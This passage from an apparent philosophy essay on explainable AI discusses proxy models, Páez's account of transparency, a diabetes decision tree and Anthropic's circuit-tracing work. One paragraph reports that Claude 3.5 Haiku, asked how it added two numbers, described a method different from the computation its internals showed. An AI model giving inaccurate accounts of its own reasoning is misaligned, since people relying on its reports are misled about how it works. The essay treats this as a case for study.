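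Both models show that the questions have to cover chances and sensitivity to small changes as well as individual results, but neither shows that an explanation can be good without supporting correct inferences. Some correct answers will also be impossible to check. The applicant can rightly say she would have got the loan if she had won the draw, but nobody can rerun that draw.

### The amended standard

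With these changes, a proxy is a good explanation for a particular reader to the extent that three things are true:

- The features it highlights, and the relations it shows between them, let her answer a wide range of what-if questions correctly.
- She can do so without consulting the target, and with little to remember or work out.
- Someone has a good reason to expect that her answers will go on being correct.

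The applicant doesn't need to know the reason, but whoever vouches for the explanation should. A lender that sends out proxy A should be able to produce the proof about its approvals and should say that the proof holds only until the model changes.

This is still a standard about correct answers. It doesn't require the proxy to work the way the target does, or readers to find it convincing. Breadth concerns which questions count, which the original definition left open. The requirement for a reason concerns how anyone could know that a low error rate will last. Economy is the largest departure, because it has nothing to do with truth. A table with a million rows and a one-sentence rule can give the same answers and so have the same error rate. But asking for a model's highlighted features already means asking for other things to be left out, so economy was implicit in the original standard,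 though it wasn't measured.

The amended standard can't always rank one explanation above another. "You would get the loan if you repaid 2" is shorter than proxy A and more useful to the applicant who earns 36 and owes 10, while proxy A covers far more people. A lender writing only to her should probably send the sentence. A lender publishing advice for everyone should choose proxy A, provided it tells people to ignore the proxy's refusals.

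## When an adequate proxy makes its target transparent

An applicant who can work out from proxy A how to get the loan has a useful explanation of the lender's model. In his 2024 paper on simple proxies, Páez makes the stronger claim that when someone understands a model through such a proxy, the model itself has become transparent to her. This is surprising because she may never have seen any part of the model. Whether he is right depends on what she needed to know about the model.

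### Opaque to whom

The best-known definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), who was writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. The lender's rule is opaque to the applicant but not to the lender's analyst, and would stop being opaque to the applicant if the lender published it. A large neural network may be essentially opaque to everyone.

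Humphreys had earlier set a demanding standard for transparency, under which a person must be able to break the process into steps that are each acceptable both alone and in combination with the others. No short proxy meets this standard, because it leaves out most of the steps. But his definition of opacity counts only the relevant elements, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that what is relevant depends on a person's interests. The same model can therefore be transparent to a loan applicant and opaque to an engineer who has to repair it.

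The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses of transparency in 2016, and Páez used them in his 2019 paper:

- *simulatability*: a person can go through the model's whole calculation herself;
- *decomposability*: she understands each part of the model, such as its inputs and weights;
- *algorithmic transparency*: she understands the algorithm, by which Lipton meant the procedure that trains the model.

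A model can be transparent in one of these senses and not in another. Someone may understand every weight in a linear model with 10,000 features but be unable to calculate its output by hand in a reasonable time. An applicant who knows the lender's rule can do the sum in her head without knowing how the lender arrived at the rule. The type of model alone does not determine how transparent it is. Lipton warned that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

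### From adequacy to transparency

Páez's argument has four steps:

1. An adequate proxy approximates the target reasonably well, and tests on users have shown that they can interpret it.
2. By studying the proxy, a user learns which features matter most to the target and how combinations of them affect its output.
3. She draws on what she already knows, as a layperson or an expert, to connect the features and outputs with things in the world.
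4. Someone who can do all this understands the target as a whole, so the target has become transparent to her.

He calls transparency a "success concept". A lender cannot make its model transparent just by publishing a proxy, because the user has to grasp how the model behaves, and she shows that she has grasped it by what she can do.

The weak point is the move from understanding the proxy to understanding the target. The user learns how the proxy turns inputs into outputs, and she understands the target only where the two agree. An applicant who understands proxy A perfectly, and trusts its refusals as well as its approvals, will wrongly believe that no pay rise could get her the loan while she owes 10.

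In 2019, Páez also required that a proxy come with enough information about its limits. He does not list this among his 2024 conditions, but the argument depends on it, because a user who knows where the proxy fails can avoid claiming to understand the target there. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) similarly argue in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that physics researchers should know the range in which a proxy is valid and how it fails outside it.

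Páez wants proxies to help people understand their targets, but physicists often build them for speed. They train a fast neural network to stand in for a slow simulation whose equations they already understand. The network may be extremely accurate, but nobody would study it to learn how the simulation works. Páez is therefore right to insist on testing whether people can understand the proxy.

### How the diabetes tree measures up

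Páez's main example is the diabetes tree. Bastani and colleagues measured how well it approximates the forest with the F1 score,

F1 = 2B / (T + F),

where T is the number of test patients the tree calls high risk, F is the number the forest calls high risk, and B is the number on whom both agree that the risk is high. A score of 1 means that they pick out exactly the same patients. For the diabetes forest, the researchers plotted the scores without printing them. The tree did better than rival trees of every size they tried, and better than a rule list. They did print figures for six other models that sort cases into classes, and these ranged from 0.84 to 0.997. None of those models had more than 34 features, however, so the figures are a poor guide to a forest with 384.

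Bastani and colleagues also proved that as their algorithm generates more artificial patients, the tree it extracts converges to the one that the same step-by-step method would build from unlimited data. That limit is not the forest itself, so a tree of 31 nodes could reach it and still often disagree with the forest.

A large enough tree would not have this problem. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer paper on the same research by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, proves that when all the features are yes/no questions, a deep enough tree built from enough samples will very probably match the target on every input. With *d* features, such a tree can need about 2ᵈ leaves. The forest in that paper had 382 features, so a matching tree could need about 10¹¹⁵ leaves. The researchers found that people struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

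To test whether people could read the tree, Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to each answer questions about the tree and the rule list. The students could skip any question that would take more than a minute or two. They were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. When asked to work out which parts of the model applied to a particular group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list.

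The study is good evidence that developers can read the tree. But Páez thinks patients gain the most from it, and nobody tested patients. By his own condition, then, we don't yet know whether the tree makes the forest transparent to them.

His account of what a patient could learn gives some reason for doubt. He says she could see that lowering her cholesterol and smoking less would together affect her classification. But smoking matters in the tree only for one group of patients, which one question in the study asked the students to identify. A patient outside that group would conclude that quitting smoking would not change her score. That is correct for the tree but may be wrong for the forest, which could use smoking where the tree does not. If she takes it as a claim about her health, it is dangerous, since smoking raises the risk of diabetes. A doctor would not make this mistake, because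 she has the expert knowledge that Páez's third step requires, but a patient may have only a hunch that the computer should be trusted.

A developer can learn much more. After seeing the branch on nail infections, the researchers checked the patient records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those who had not seen a doctor before had a higher risk than those who had seen one once, which fits the physician's guess that the diagnoses indicated earlier visits. A standard ranking of the forest's features by influence would not have revealed this, because none of the features on that branch was in the top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative one within this group (−0.098).

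The researchers also extracted a tree from a forest trained on another healthcare provider's patients, and found that the two providers recorded the same condition differently. One of the codes for high cholesterol appeared in the records of 2% of patients at the first provider and 19% at the other. A developer who noticed this would hesitate to use a forest trained on one provider's patients to classify the other's.

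She could also add the number of doctor's visits as a feature and train a new forest. But she couldn't find the pattern in the existing forest and remove it, because the extracted tree does not show which of the forest's trees produce it.

The tree doesn't show her or the patient how well the forest predicts diabetes. The forest's F1 score against the patients' real diagnoses was only 0.24. If about 12% of the test patients had diabetes, as in the data overall, calling every patient high risk would have scored 0.21. The longer paper reports an AUC of 0.84 for the forest, so the forest may be much better at ranking patients than at sorting them into two groups. Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that a readable proxy may give someone a modest understanding of a model without any understanding of what the model predicts.

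### The same outputs from different steps

Even a proxy that matched the forest on every patient might not show how the forest works. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying any system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the information, and the *implementation* level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

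The lender's rule shows how the levels come apart. Two programs could both calculate income minus twice the debt. For the applicant who earns 36 and owes 10, they would work like this:

| Program | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the debt twice | 36 − 10 = 26 | 26 − 10 = 16 |
| Double the debt first | 2 × 10 = 20 | 36 − 20 = 16 |

Since both programs give every applicant the same score, submitting applications would never show which one the lender uses. Greif discusses this as "multiple realisability", which means that different sets of elementary operations can perform the same overall function.

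An applicant has no reason to care which program the lender uses, but an engineer might. Suppose the lender's system can't store a number above 1,000. A debt of 600 would then cause an error in the program that doubles it, but not in the one that subtracts it twice. Someone who knows the steps can predict this failure, while someone who has only watched the outputs would discover it only if an applicant happened to have a very large debt.

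Páez accepts this limit. He says simple proxies work only at the computational level, and developers who need to change a model's steps or its hardware must use other tools. So he should conclude that the target becomes transparent in what it does, which is weaker than transparency in any of Lipton's three senses. A doctor with the diabetes tree can reproduce many of the forest's outputs, but she can't go through the forest's calculation, she doesn't know its parts, and she can't learn from the tree how developers trained the forest.

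### Did Páez change his mind?

In 2019 Páez seemed to want more than this. He borrowed a distinction from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Someone has a *mechanistic* understanding of why an alarm clock beeps if she knows that a circuit has closed and connected the buzzer to its power supply. She has a *functional* understanding if she knows that the clock's owner set it in order to wake up. Páez extended functional understanding to include knowing how a model's decisions vary with its inputs, and argued that researchers should seek more than this kind of understanding. Besides his worry that an accurate model's patterns might not hold in future, he gave two other reasons. Designers of purely functional explanations are more likely to fit them to what users want to hear, and if a model harms someone, a record of past accuracy isn't enough to establish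 who is to blame.

By 2024 he was recommending proxies that describe only how outputs depend on inputs, and praising them for supplying "functional" information. He seemed to have adopted what he once rejected, but the tension was already there in 2019, when he recommended decision trees as proxies even though a tree extracted only from a model's answers can't reveal a mechanism.

Páez's two positions are consistent if his 2019 criticism was really aimed at the scattered knowledge people get from changing a few inputs. A good proxy also concerns only inputs and outputs, but its general rules let a user work out the answer for a case nobody has tried. On this reading, he has to give up the suggestion that the rules describe the model's inner workings.

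He can do so because his reasons don't require knowledge of a mechanism. The diabetes tree gave a physician grounds to doubt one of the forest's patterns, though neither she nor the researchers knew which steps produced it. As for blame, Boge describes a case from Baum and colleagues (2022) in which an automated hiring system ranks a Black woman last, perhaps because of her race and gender. Baum and colleagues argue that a manager with a suitable explanation of the recommendation can be directly responsible for following it. The manager would need to know which features led to her ranking, not how the system processed them. And a company can tailor a story about a mechanism to its customers just as easily as any other explanation.

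### Replacing a model's parts

Some researchers do want to know the steps, and build proxies from a model's internals. The best-known example, *Circuit Tracing* (2025) from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to build a *replacement model* for a language model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and then a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each word. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder, and left the attention unchanged. The transcoder reproduces the blocks' outputs using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often say what a feature represents. Sparse autoencoders also produce such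 features, but they only describe what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder imitates what the blocks do, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another.

When the researchers ran the replacement on its own, it gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases, partly because errors in one layer carry over to the next. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add a correction. If g(x) is the output of the original block and h(x) is the transcoder's, then

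g(x) = h(x) + [ g(x) − h(x) ],

and they record the part in brackets once and hold it fixed. With the corrections in place, the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt. But the equation is true for any h, however bad, so the match is no evidence that the replacement works like the original.

In the loan example, the earlier proxy that subtracts only half the debt gives our applicant a score of 31, while the lender gives her 16. A correction of −15 makes the two scores agree. But if she then repays 5, the corrected proxy gives her 33.5 − 15 = 18.5, which is too low for approval, while the lender gives her 26 and approves the loan.

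The researchers check the replacement by strengthening or suppressing a feature inside the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the replacement predicts. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers substituted features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not have answered this way.

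A similar test would reveal which program the lender uses. An engineer could add 4 to the result of the first step. The applicant's score would then rise from 16 to 20 if the program subtracts the debt twice, or fall to 12 if it doubles the debt first.

The method often fails. Its developers said that it gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The corrections stand for parts of the calculation that nobody has interpreted, so the more the output depends on them, the less the trace explains. Because the researchers copy the attention from the original, a trace can show what the model did with the word "Dallas" but not why it attended to that word. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The replacement may also reach the right output by steps that the original doesn't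 use, and interventions can expose this only for the links that somebody tests. Each trace is a local proxy that covers a single prompt, and the next prompt may need a different one.

Traces can nonetheless correct a mistake that no comparison of outputs would catch. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the trace showed two processes running in parallel, one estimating the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A reader who believed this would predict the right answer to most sums but be wrong about how the model finds it.

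### Which kind of transparency a reader gets

How much of a model becomes transparent depends on which match between the proxy and the target somebody has checked.

| What the user comes to understand | What someone has to check | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model will do | The answers that people like the user read off the proxy, against the target's real outputs | Applicants, patients, auditors |
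| Which steps the model goes through | Predictions about what happens when someone changes the target's internal variables | Developers |
| Why those outputs make sense, if they do | Independent evidence about the disease or whatever else the model predicts | Doctors, scientists |

An explanation that passes one check can still fail another. Even a perfect trace of a language model's features would not help a loan applicant, and a decision tree that an applicant can read will not help an engineer find a faulty step.

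People get a false sense of transparency when they mistake one kind of match for another, or assume that a match extends further than anyone has checked. The longer paper on the diabetes tree comes close to encouraging this. It suggests that if an expert approves of the tree's reasoning, a hospital can use the forest, confident that it is probably free of significant bias. But suppose the forest misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 3% of patients. The expert could approve of a tree that agrees with the forest on the other 97% of patients and shows no trace of this bias, because the bias would lie entirely in the cases where the tree and the forest differ.

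Users may be too willing to believe that they understand. Boge reports that people at a conference had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot that nobody understood, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Anyone who sells such a robot has a strong motive to offer an explanation that reassures patients, and a simple proxy would reassure them even if it was inaccurate. Páez himself admitted in 2019 that proxies can provide "false assurances of comprehensibility".

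We can reveal the problem by asking people about cases where the proxy and the target disagree, but not by asking them whether they understand. For example, we could ask someone who has proxy A whether earning 4 more would get our applicant the loan. If he says no, he has mistaken the proxy for the lender's model. If he says he can't tell from what he has been given, he knows the limits of his understanding.
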